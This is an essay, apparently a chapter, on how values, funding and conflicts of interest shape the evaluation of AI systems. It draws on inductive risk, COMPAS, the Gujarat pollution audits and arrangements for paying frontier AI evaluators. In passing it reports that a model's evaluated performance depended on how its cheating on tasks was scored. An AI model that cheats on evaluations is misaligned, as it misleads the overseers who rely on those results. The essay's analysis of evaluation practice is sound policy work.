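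In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should estimate the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. A scientist testing the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus cannot tell from the hypothesis how harmful a mistake would be, because it doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys. An evaluator could likewise report a 15% probability that a CV model is seriously unfair to some group, and let the hospital and the supermarket decide whether to use it.

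Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is right, so the same problem arises. His point is clever but not very damaging, since a slightly wrong probability is usually less serious than a wrong verdict.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas made the more practical objection that scientists make risky choices long before they reach a conclusion. Toxicologists, for example, choose a standard of statistical significance. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Only a better study, such as one with more animals, reduces both kinds of error, but a two-year cancer study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

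Scientists also have to classify what they see. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that they had dosed with dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Other pathologists later examined the same slides of female rats' livers, once for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and once for the paper industry. Heather Douglas compares how many rats they judged to have liver tumours:

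| Daily dose per kilogram of body weight | Dow, 1978 | For the EPA, 1980 | For the paper industry, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 nanogram | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 nanograms | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 nanograms | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

The figures don't prove that the pathologists found what their sponsors wanted. Pathologists had adopted new categories for liver abnormalities in the 1980s, and the 1990 panel also counted fewer tumours in rats that had received no dioxin. All three assessments found significantly more tumours at the two higher doses. But the seven members of the 1990 panel could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities and decided by majority vote. Rules may be too lax, and allow more cancer, if pathologists treat every borderline slide as harmless, or needlessly expensive if they treat them all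 as tumours. Maine relaxed its regulation of dioxin after the 1990 assessment.

Concealing the doses from the pathologists would normally prevent them from favouring one group of rats. Here it could not work completely, because liver damage revealed which rats had received the higher doses.

AI evaluators face such choices. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on whether it counted cheating as failure or success. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the rate of harmful answers depends on the scoring rule as well as the model. An evaluator who counts borderline answers as harmful will report a higher rate for the same model, and someone who receives only the final figure cannot recalculate it under a different rule. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore works only in part, because evaluators can leave the decision about a system to others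 but must still make many choices to reach a probability. They can disclose those choices and show how the result would change under different ones.

In Heather Douglas's account, values can help determine how much evidence to require, but they never count as evidence themselves. An evaluator who hopes a model is safe therefore can't treat that hope as a reason to believe it is.

### The threshold for blocking a system

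A simple model shows how the costs of the two possible mistakes affect the decision. Let *p* be the probability that a system is unacceptably harmful, *H* the cost of wrongly clearing it, and *C* the cost of wrongly blocking it. Clearing the system has an expected cost of *pH*, because the cost arises only if the system is harmful. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, because the cost arises only if the system is acceptable. Blocking is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as:

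*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If wrongly clearing the system is nine times as bad as wrongly blocking it, a regulator should block it whenever the chance of harm is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, even if the system is probably acceptable.

A developer may bear only part of the harm its system causes, for example through lawsuits and lost sales. Suppose the harm from releasing an unsafe system, *H*, is nine times the loss from blocking a safe one, *C*. If the developer bears a third of *H* but all of *C*, blocking minimizes its expected loss only when the probability that the system is unsafe is above 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. If everyone agrees that the probability is 20%, society's expected loss is 1.8*C* from releasing the system and 0.8*C* from blocking it, while the developer's is 0.6*C* from releasing it and 0.8*C* from blocking it. The developer would therefore release a system that society should block,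 even if its staff assessed the evidence perfectly and reported it honestly.

The developer's threshold also depends on its share of *C*. If it bore a third of both costs, its threshold would be 10%, the same as society's. An evaluator's incentives can also make it too cautious, even if it is independent of the developer. If it took all the blame for clearing a harmful system but only a third of the blame for blocking a useful one, its threshold would be below 4%.

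In practice nobody can measure these quantities well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. Engineers can specify most of the ways a nuclear reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose model that people use in countless settings.

Frontier developers mostly avoid the calculation. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they usually define acceptable risk by capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards) rather than by the likelihood and severity of harm. Many also assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. These methods are easier to apply, but they still involve judgements about *H* and *C*. A developer that sets a high capability threshold accepts more risk, even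 if it never states how much.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 a dispute over COMPAS, software that many American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, showed how people can agree on the data and still disagree about whether a system is fair. For its investigation *Machine Bias*, the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether they faced new criminal charges over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

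The vendor, Northpointe, instead measured what share of the defendants COMPAS rated as medium or high risk went on to reoffend. The figures were 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so such a rating meant about the same thing for both groups. Both sides used the same data, and both sets of figures were correct.

Small numbers show why the software could not have satisfied both measures. Imagine two groups of 100 defendants, in which 50 people from group A and 20 from group B will reoffend:

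| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

This software is fair by Northpointe's measure, because 80% of the people rated high risk in each group reoffend, but unfair by ProPublica's, because people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high risk if they are in group A. To make the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk 20% in both groups, the software would have to wrongly rate 12 more people in group B as high risk. Only 16 of the 32 people rated high risk in group B would then reoffend, or 50%, compared with 80% in group A. The software could instead reduce group A's rate of wrong ratings to 5% and keep the share of high-risk people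 who reoffend at 80% in both groups, but it would then miss 40 of group A's 50 reoffenders.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this conflict always arises unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. The rates of reoffending are also doubtful, because researchers usually know only about arrests and charges. If the police are more likely to arrest people from one group for the same behaviour, the data will exaggerate the difference.

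Both measures are reasonable, because a judge wants to know how likely a high-risk defendant is to reoffend, and a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of a wrong rating. Northpointe preferred the measure on which its product did well, which gave readers reason to be suspicious. An independent evaluator would still have had to choose a measure or report both, but would have had no financial reason to leave out the unflattering one.

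### Detachment, procedure and criticism

Heather Douglas (2004), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, distinguishes eight meanings of "objective" and argues that none of them reduces to the others. Three are especially relevant to evaluators.

Detached evaluators base their conclusions on evidence rather than on what they wish were true. They can still have values and consider one kind of error worse than another. Rules against owning shares in the developer or accepting fees that depend on the result mainly protect this detachment, and cannot prevent honest mistakes such as trusting a faulty test.

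Objectivity can also mean that everyone who follows a procedure gets the same result, as with marking a multiple-choice exam. The 80% ratio that US regulators use to assess hiring is one such procedure. It leaves little room for an evaluator's prejudices, but whoever wrote the rule had to choose what to count and where to set the cut-off. Because of such choices, ProPublica and Northpointe could each have followed an agreed procedure perfectly and still disagreed about COMPAS.

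Written procedures can nevertheless improve on unaided judgement. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research in which simple mechanical rules often outperformed clinicians' unstructured judgements. Goldfarb's team interviewed experts about how to judge AI models' answers on the news, and turned their reasoning into written standards. Two experts then separately applied the standards for source quality. Their agreement was 0.83 on one measure and 0.69 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This suggests that the standards are fairly clear, although people can also agree when they apply a bad standard. When a larger group of experts still disagrees, Forum AI takes a majority vote, as the pathologists did.

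A third kind of objectivity comes from open criticism. The philosopher Helen Longino argued that science is objective to the degree that criticism can change its conclusions. This requires recognised ways to make criticisms, shared standards for judging them, and a community that responds to them and whose members have equal intellectual authority. It also helps if the critics have different values, because people who share an assumption are unlikely to notice it.

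By this standard, an evaluation can fall short even if the evaluator is detached and follows a good procedure, because a developer that controls publication can keep critics from seeing the evidence. There can be good reasons for secrecy, however. Forum AI publishes its standards but withholds its test questions so that developers cannot tune their models to them. As a result, outsiders cannot check whether the questions are any good.

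In the COMPAS dispute, objectivity came mostly from criticism. ProPublica published its data, so Northpointe could reanalyse them and academics could work out why the two sides disagreed. A single detached expert using one approved measure might never have noticed that another measure gave a conflicting result. But criticism is slow, and a regulator with ten days to decide about a model may have to rely on detachment and procedure.

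### Whether affected people should take part

If critics with different values improve an assessment, the people a system affects seem obvious critics to include. They often know things that evaluators don't. Job applicants, for example, can explain what a gap in a CV usually means and what happened to them after a rejection. Affected people also bear much of the harm when a system is wrongly cleared, so it would be odd to estimate *H* without asking them. Assessing ethical risk also requires judgements about what people owe each other, and engineers have no special authority to make those.

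Expert panels do not necessarily include the views of people who depend on decisions that others make with AI. Goldfarb and colleagues want panels with a range of professional and intellectual backgrounds, but the senior practitioners they describe include former intelligence directors, hospital leaders and finance executives. These people may disagree about a great deal and still have little idea what it is like to depend on such a decision.

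Participation could replace expertise with advocacy. A campaigning group may dismiss evidence that weakens its case. Volunteers may not be typical, and people who would benefit from a system may not know that they would lose out if a regulator blocked it. Heather Douglas acknowledges that a discussion needs some shared standards and competence, but that strict requirements would exclude many of the people who might notice a shared mistake. The number of people who hold a view also can't settle whether it is true. Goldman remarks that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, that would give a layperson no good reason to believe them.

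People affected by an AI system should have influence over the values used to assess it and a right to challenge the evidence, but no vote on what the evidence shows, such as how many CVs a hiring tool rejected. They can help decide which harms evaluators test for and how serious each kind of error is, and they can point out missing data or doubtful assumptions. The same rule should apply to developers, who are also advocates and usually have far more influence. Evidence and values are sometimes hard to separate, as in the classification of borderline liver slides, which depends on both. Evaluators can then publish the results under each reasonable choice.

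### What a biased report is worth

A conflict of interest does the most damage to favourable reports. Suppose that 30% of systems of a certain kind are unacceptable. Evaluators detect 80% of the unacceptable ones and raise false alarms about 10% of the acceptable ones. Now suppose that developers suppress half of all adverse findings and that the public sees clean reports in their place. For 1,000 systems, the numbers are:

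| | Unacceptable systems | Acceptable systems | Share unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Clean reports, no suppression | 60 | 630 | about 9% |
| Clean reports, half of adverse findings suppressed | 180 | 665 | about 21% |

An honest clean report lowers the probability that a system is unacceptable from 30% to about 9%. When some adverse findings are suppressed, an identically worded report lowers it only to about 21%. Adverse reports remain as informative as before, since about 77% of the systems that receive one are unacceptable in both cases. Readers can therefore usually believe a developer that admits to a problem, but they have more reason to doubt a clean report.

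The difference can change decisions. A regulator with a threshold of 10% should clear a system after an honest clean report, but not after a clean report from the biased process. A developer with a threshold of 25% would release the system after either. Even if developers suppressed only one adverse finding in 20, the figure for clean reports would rise to just over 10%.

If the regulator trusted the biased reports, it would wrongly clear 180 systems and wrongly block 35. With *H* equal to 9*C*, the loss from those mistakes would be 1,655*C*. The loss would be 610*C* with honest reports, and 700*C* if the regulator ignored the reports and blocked every system. A regulator that believed the biased reports would therefore do worse than one that ignored them. A regulator that knew about the suppression would block every system, so the evaluations would not affect its decisions.

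These results assume that a clean report replaces each suppressed finding. If developers published nothing instead, clean reports would keep their value. Readers who knew an evaluation had taken place could treat the silence as seriously as an adverse report.

However, independence doesn't make a weak test informative. Kaur considers a test in which 520 prompts produce no harmful answers. If an unacceptable model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 100 and an acceptable one to half as many, this result would reduce the probability that the model is unacceptable from 30% to about 3%. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result would reduce it only to about 25%. An honest report on the rarer harm would therefore be less informative than the biased report in the example above, because the test could hardly distinguish an acceptable model from an unacceptable one.

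An assessment can be accurate without being independent. Dow's own toxicologists reported that dioxin was associated with liver tumours, and regulators relied on their study for years. An AI developer's staff may run better tests than any outsider and report the results truthfully. But people who cannot check the tests have no easy way to distinguish that developer from one that hides bad results. An independent evaluator with a sound test and freedom to publish gives them a reason to believe favourable results that the developer's word alone cannot easily provide.

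## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

In most industries, a company that needs an audit hires its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no audit market that worked differently. Government inspections, such as those of American nursing homes, are an exception. AI developers mostly follow the usual pattern, choosing which outside evaluators to invite and sometimes paying them.

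### How payment can affect a judgement without a bribe

An evaluator that depends on repeat business can lose money by reporting a problem. Suppose an evaluator assesses a developer's models once a year, and each year the developer has a 90% chance of renewing the contract. The evaluator can then expect nine more evaluations. If an adverse report reduces the chance of the next renewal to 50%, the evaluator can expect only five. The report costs it four years' expected profit from this client, even though nobody has offered it anything or threatened it.

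A false report is also risky if someone might expose it. Suppose an evaluator would lose all its future work if exposed, a total of 30 evaluations across its clients. If the chance of exposure is one in 50, the expected loss is 0.6 evaluations, far less than the four it would lose by being honest. If the chance is one in five, the expected loss is six, and the evaluator does better by being honest. Whether payment corrupts an evaluator therefore depends partly on how often anyone checks its work.

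Few evaluators would calculate like this, and the bias need not be conscious. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research by Max Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try.

A developer can also get a biased result from unbiased evaluators by choosing among them. Suppose honest evaluators each miss 20% of unacceptable systems, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that commissions reports from three of them and publishes only the most favourable will get a clean report on an unacceptable system 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Once evaluators know that clients shop around, a reputation for leniency attracts work. Lenient evaluators can also charge less, because a report costs little to write if its conclusion doesn't depend on any testing.

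The conflict is most direct when the fee depends on the result. Credit rating agencies used to earn much of their fee only if the company issuing a bond used their rating. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to be paid in advance. A fee that depends on accuracy, by contrast, may make an auditor more honest.

### The Gujarat pollution-audit experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to get a yearly audit from an outside firm. Auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The factories chose and paid the auditors. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports, but hardly anyone checked the auditors'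 work. The measurements at a textile factory, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees. Factories reported paying only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, they randomly placed 233 factories in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

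1. The researchers assigned auditors at random, and each factory had to use the one it got.
2. A central pool, rather than the factory, paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of proper measurements and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
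4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to factories in the old system, to compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of factories just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Very low readings might have attracted attention, so auditors seem to have invented figures that were legal but unremarkable.

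Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the old system's audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reports remained, as auditors in the new system still put 39% of factories just below the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories in the new system. Replacing dishonest firms with honest ones therefore does not fully explain the improvement.

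Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and her colleagues belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the estimated effect comes from a few extremely high readings at factories in the old system. Duflo and colleagues believe these readings were genuine, but limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations.

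Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because more honest reports changed what factories did mainly where the board was likely to act on them. When the board found a factory polluting at more than ten times the limit, it issued a closure warning or ordered the factory's power cut off more than 70% of the time. For factories less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

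The experiment cannot show how much each part of the new system contributed, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but there was no randomly chosen group without it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, because a factory could pay its assigned auditor on the side if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business if auditors were not randomly assigned. They also warn that two years may be too short to reveal new problems, such as collusion between auditors and the people who check them. They put the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but call these figures "far from definitive".

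Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. 3ie, which helped fund the study, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the board introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015, after waiting three years for the court's approval. By 2019 it still had not introduced independent rechecks at the factories. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but continued to let factories certify themselves. The 80% reduction in false reports came from a system that included rechecks, so Gujarat's present system may not do as well.

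### Bond ratings and drug studies

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) also tested whether an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay depends on who pays for it. Until 1974 Standard & Poor's charged the investors who used its ratings, and then it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. The paper used Moody's ratings of the same bonds as a benchmark because Moody's was already charging issuers. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's before the change, but afterwards its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds that created a greater conflict of interest, either because the agency could expect higher fees from the issuer or because the bond was of lower credit quality.

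This is good evidence that the payer affects the rating, but it doesn't show that the higher ratings were wrong. After the change, agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors, perhaps because issuers shared more private information with the agencies they hired. A developer might likewise tell a contractor more than it would tell an outsider. If so, payment could make an evaluator both better informed and more biased.

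Ratings can also be biased when investors pay for them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings favoured the interests of the investors who paid. An investor who already owns a bond, for instance, would prefer a high rating. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the ratings.

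The evidence from medicine covers many more studies. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

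Lundh and colleagues could not explain the difference by the usual signs of poor research. The sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments about as fairly as the other studies did, and were better at concealing who had received which treatment. Manufacturers may simply sponsor studies of their most promising products, but they can also influence a study in ways that these checks miss, for example by comparing a new drug with too low a dose of a rival. A reader who finds no fault with the methods of an AI evaluation should still ask who chose the test.

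### How far this evidence applies to AI

An evaluator of frontier models may be under more pressure to keep its clients than a pollution auditor in Gujarat. Each audit team there could work for up to 15 factories a year, and hundreds of factories needed an audit. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that lost one as a client could lose much of its work. An evaluator that charges nothing can still lose access to a developer's models, and with it the chance to do the research that attracts staff and donors.

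Underpaid audits are probably a problem in AI evaluation too. If a developer offers too little money or time for thorough tests, an evaluator may have to choose between a superficial assessment and none. But the evidence from Gujarat is not a reason to assume that AI evaluators invent results. Auditors there fabricated readings in a market that almost everyone involved considered corrupt. METR, by contrast, has published the weaknesses of its own work and the restrictions OpenAI placed on it.

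Back-checks are harder on AI systems than on factory waste water. Two laboratories that measure the same water should get similar figures. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, however, varied enormously depending on how it scored cheating, so a second team could get a very different result without either team being dishonest. A developer could preserve the version that the first team tested and let the second team repeat a sample of the tests under the same scoring rule. This would expose invented results, but it would not reveal whether the rule was badly chosen.

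Random assignment also requires enough qualified evaluators. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked at the factories in the study. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that organisations specialising in third-party assessment of frontier models were few and new, and that all the main ones were in the United States or the United Kingdom. These organisations also focus on different risks. Apollo Research, for example, concentrates on deception by AI models, and SecureBio on biological risks. Randomly assigning SecureBio to test for deception would make the evaluation more independent but probably worse.

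Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that, where starting an audit is costly, it might be better to assign auditors for several years. They add that an auditor with few competitors may have more reason to protect its reputation, but that American experience shows this incentive is not always enough without regulators.

The Gujarat model looks more suitable for hiring software. Many vendors and employers use similar systems, and checking their records requires fairly common skills. A second auditor could recalculate the share of applicants from each group whom the supermarket rejected, or visit a store to see whether managers read low-scoring CVs. But someone would have to require the audits and act on the results. Around 30% of the factories in the Gujarat experiment filed no audit in a typical year, despite a legal duty and the threat of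 closure, and the new system did not significantly change that share.

### Who funds evaluations of frontier models

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) gives the broadest picture of who evaluates frontier models and who pays. Its researchers listed all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. They traced each evaluation to the organisation that performed it and to that organisation's funders.

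Developers performed 68% of these evaluations themselves. The remaining 166 or so amounted to just over two per system card. The same few outside evaluators appeared in the cards of several developers, and some had received funding from developers whose systems they helped to evaluate. Much of the money came from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. The researchers found that funding was significantly more concentrated than it would have been if allocated by chance.

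Concentrated funding may make agreement between evaluators weaker evidence than it looks, although it does not show that any evaluator was biased. Two organisations that rely on the same foundation may share its assumptions about which dangers are important, and both may avoid conclusions that would disappoint it. A change in one funder's strategy could also weaken several evaluators at once.

The researchers describe their map as preliminary, and it includes only what evaluators and funders disclose. It also counts an afternoon's test the same as a three-month investigation. Because the map starts from developers' own documents, it leaves out work that developers chose not to cite, which probably includes much of the criticism from people they never invited. The 68% figure therefore applies to the evaluations that developers report, not to all serious work on frontier models.

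### Anthropic and Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave, assessing whether they act as their developer intends, and testing safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation, so the total is not simply a fee from Anthropic to Accenture.

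Anthropic chose Accenture and will fund the work directly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this in the announcement. The admission doesn't reduce the conflict of interest, though critics can now more easily ask when the arrangement will change.

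Accenture also has extensive business with Anthropic beyond evaluation. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc. When the two expanded their partnership in December 2025, Anthropic named Accenture a premier partner for AI coding and announced a joint product to help technology chiefs adopt AI. They also planned to invest together in a centre within Accenture to design services based on Claude. A very critical report on Claude could therefore hurt products that Accenture uses and sells, even if its evaluation fee were guaranteed.

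The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would exclude evaluators that do other significant business with frontier companies, and Accenture appears to fall into that category. The arrangement also seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement in October that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they assess. Anthropic might reply that Accenture does not depend on it. Even $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion.

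An evaluator's size does not fully protect its independence, however. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $52 million in fees in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but it was a very important client for the Houston office that audited it. It would be useful to know whether the pay and promotion of Accenture's evaluators depend on the company's wider relationship with Anthropic, and whether the managers who sell Claude have authority over them.

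Eight days before its expanded partnership with Anthropic, Accenture announced one with OpenAI that included ChatGPT for tens of thousands of Accenture's staff, TechInformed reported. The OpenAI partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it also gives Accenture commercial reasons to want frontier AI in general to look safe enough for its clients to buy.

There are good reasons to involve a company like Accenture. It sees how businesses and governments use AI in practice, which evaluators who test only the model cannot see. It can also hire far more people than a small nonprofit. METR and SecureBio also work with Anthropic as evaluators and could reveal problems that Accenture missed. All three, however, work at Anthropic's invitation. For now, Accenture is better described as a second-party evaluator than a third-party one, however carefully its staff do the work.

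### Other ways to choose and pay evaluators

A reform can change who chooses an evaluator without changing who pays. Under Gujarat's current rules, factories still pay for their audits, but the fee is fixed and software assigns the auditor, so neither the factory nor the board's officials can pick a lenient one. Conversely, a foundation may pay the evaluator while the developer can still decline to invite it back. Taking the choice away from the developer probably matters more than finding another source of money, because a developer gains little influence from a payment it cannot withhold.

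| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The developer | The developer | Keeping the client |
| Unpaid work with free model use | The developer and evaluator, by agreement | The evaluator's donors, while the developer supplies the computing | Keeping access |
| Philanthropy | A foundation chooses whom to support, but the developer may control access | The foundation | Donors' priorities and interests |
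| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers jointly | Developers as a group |
| Levy | A public body, perhaps by lottery | Developers, by law | The body that distributes the money |
| Public money | A government or public institute | Taxpayers | Ministers and budgets |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer's exposure to losses |

**Unpaid work and philanthropy.** An evaluator that takes no fee avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, and free computing from the developer lets it run tests it could not otherwise afford. The developer can still end the relationship, and the evaluator may come to rely on the computing for other projects, as METR does for some of its research. Someone else must also pay the staff, and donors have interests of their own, sometimes including shares in AI companies. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments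 of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls philanthropy unpredictable and too small to support evaluation on the scale required.

Adan and colleagues found that African projects such as those of Sunbird and Lelapa had produced high-quality evaluations, but that one-off funding does not let evaluators follow a model through its updates or build long-term expertise. None of the projects they studied documented a permanent evaluation team with its own computing resources and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's AI safety institute had the team and the mandate but, on the public record, not the computing resources. Evaluators who constantly need new grants are also less free to displease a funder or a developer.

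Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They take the idea partly from the German inspection associations called TÜV. After a steam boiler explosion killed someone at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers.

Each developer might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund run by an independent nonprofit, with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this contribution at $10 million to $50 million for a top company. Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture would average much more, at $200 million a year, so the cost does not seem to be a serious obstacle. The fund would set minimum qualifications for assessors and move them between companies after a fixed period, and assessors would have a protected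 way to report interference.

With such a fund, no developer could easily punish an assessor by withdrawing its fee. Developers might still exert influence as a group, because they all gain from lenient assessments and, if contributions were voluntary, several could threaten to leave the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum should convene the founders and supply the first money, but the forum is an association of developers. Its members should have no say over individual appointments or over how much an assessor receives after an unfavourable report.

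A government could fund evaluators through a compulsory levy on AI developers, so that developers could not threaten to withdraw their money. Public companies in the United States already pay mandatory fees to support the board that oversees their auditors. An AI levy could pay for the evaluations as well as their oversight. Developers would then lobby over the rate and who distributed the money, and an evaluator might worry about offending the official in charge. Setting the levy by a fixed formula and assigning qualified evaluators at random would give that official less discretion.

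*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that societies should fund tests of frontier AI as a public good, just as they fund national measurement laboratories. Everyone benefits from reliable tests, including people who would never buy one. The paper proposes public institutes with independent governance, legal protection from the companies they evaluate, and enough money to pay leading experts. These institutes could also study harms that no developer would pay anyone to investigate.

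Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, distinguish evaluations that governments develop themselves from those they commission from contractors or support through grants. Contractors and grant-holders can bring skills that a ministry lacks, but they depend on the ministry for future income, as a private auditor depends on its client. A government may also want to attract AI companies or use their models in its armed forces, which gives it reasons to dislike unfavourable findings. Multi-year budgets and a legal right to publish would make evaluators more independent, although a legislature could still cut their funding later.

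Several American bills would have government-licensed private organisations certify frontier developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay these organisations, which would recreate the conflict of interest. The essay proposes that the law instead require developers to carry insurance against liability for the harm they cause, so that insurers would have to assess the risk with their own money at stake.

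Suppose a developer must buy $1 billion of insurance, and there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs at least that much. An insurer needs to charge about $10 million a year just to cover its expected losses. If a lenient assessor persuades it that the chance is only 0.2%, it will charge about $2 million and lose about $8 million a year on average. The insurer eventually loses money if it relies on assessments that are too lenient, whereas an ordinary auditor keeps its fee even when it is too lenient. An insurer can also offer a lower premium to a developer that improves its safeguards.

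However, the incentive stops at the policy's limit. In this example, an accident that caused $100 billion of harm would cost the insurer no more than one that caused $1 billion, so the insurer would have no financial reason to distinguish between them. Even without a limit, a very large catastrophe could bankrupt an insurer. Insurers also learn from past claims, and there may be none for the worst AI risks until a catastrophe has already happened. An insurer competing for customers might underestimate a rare danger for years and still make a profit.

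Insurance would also do little about harm for which nobody can successfully sue. Koivula and Tlaie, who favour lower premiums for developers that undergo credible assessments, say that this would need strong liability laws. Few of the supermarket's rejected applicants would know to make a claim, so the insurer would have little reason to investigate. Even an insurer that assessed the risk accurately could keep its findings private, because it needs them only to set a price. A compulsory insurance law meant to give outsiders an assessment they could rely on would therefore also have to require publication.

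## Shareholdings, careers and social ties

An evaluator that takes no fee can still have ties to the developer. Its staff may own shares in the developer, have worked there, hope to work there, or live with someone who works there. Its donors may have made their money from the developer. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) defines a conflict of interest as any situation in which financial or other personal considerations could compromise a researcher's professional judgement, a definition broad enough to include most of these ties.

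Rules on conflicts of interest are usually strictest about shares, but the hope of a job can be a stronger incentive. Suppose an evaluator who earns $200,000 a year owns $500,000 of a developer's shares, and a damaging report would lower the share price by 2%. The report would cost the evaluator $10,000. A colleague on the same salary owns no shares but may get a job with the developer at $800,000 a year. If the report reduced the chance of an offer by five percentage points, the colleague's expected loss would be $30,000 for each year in the new job.

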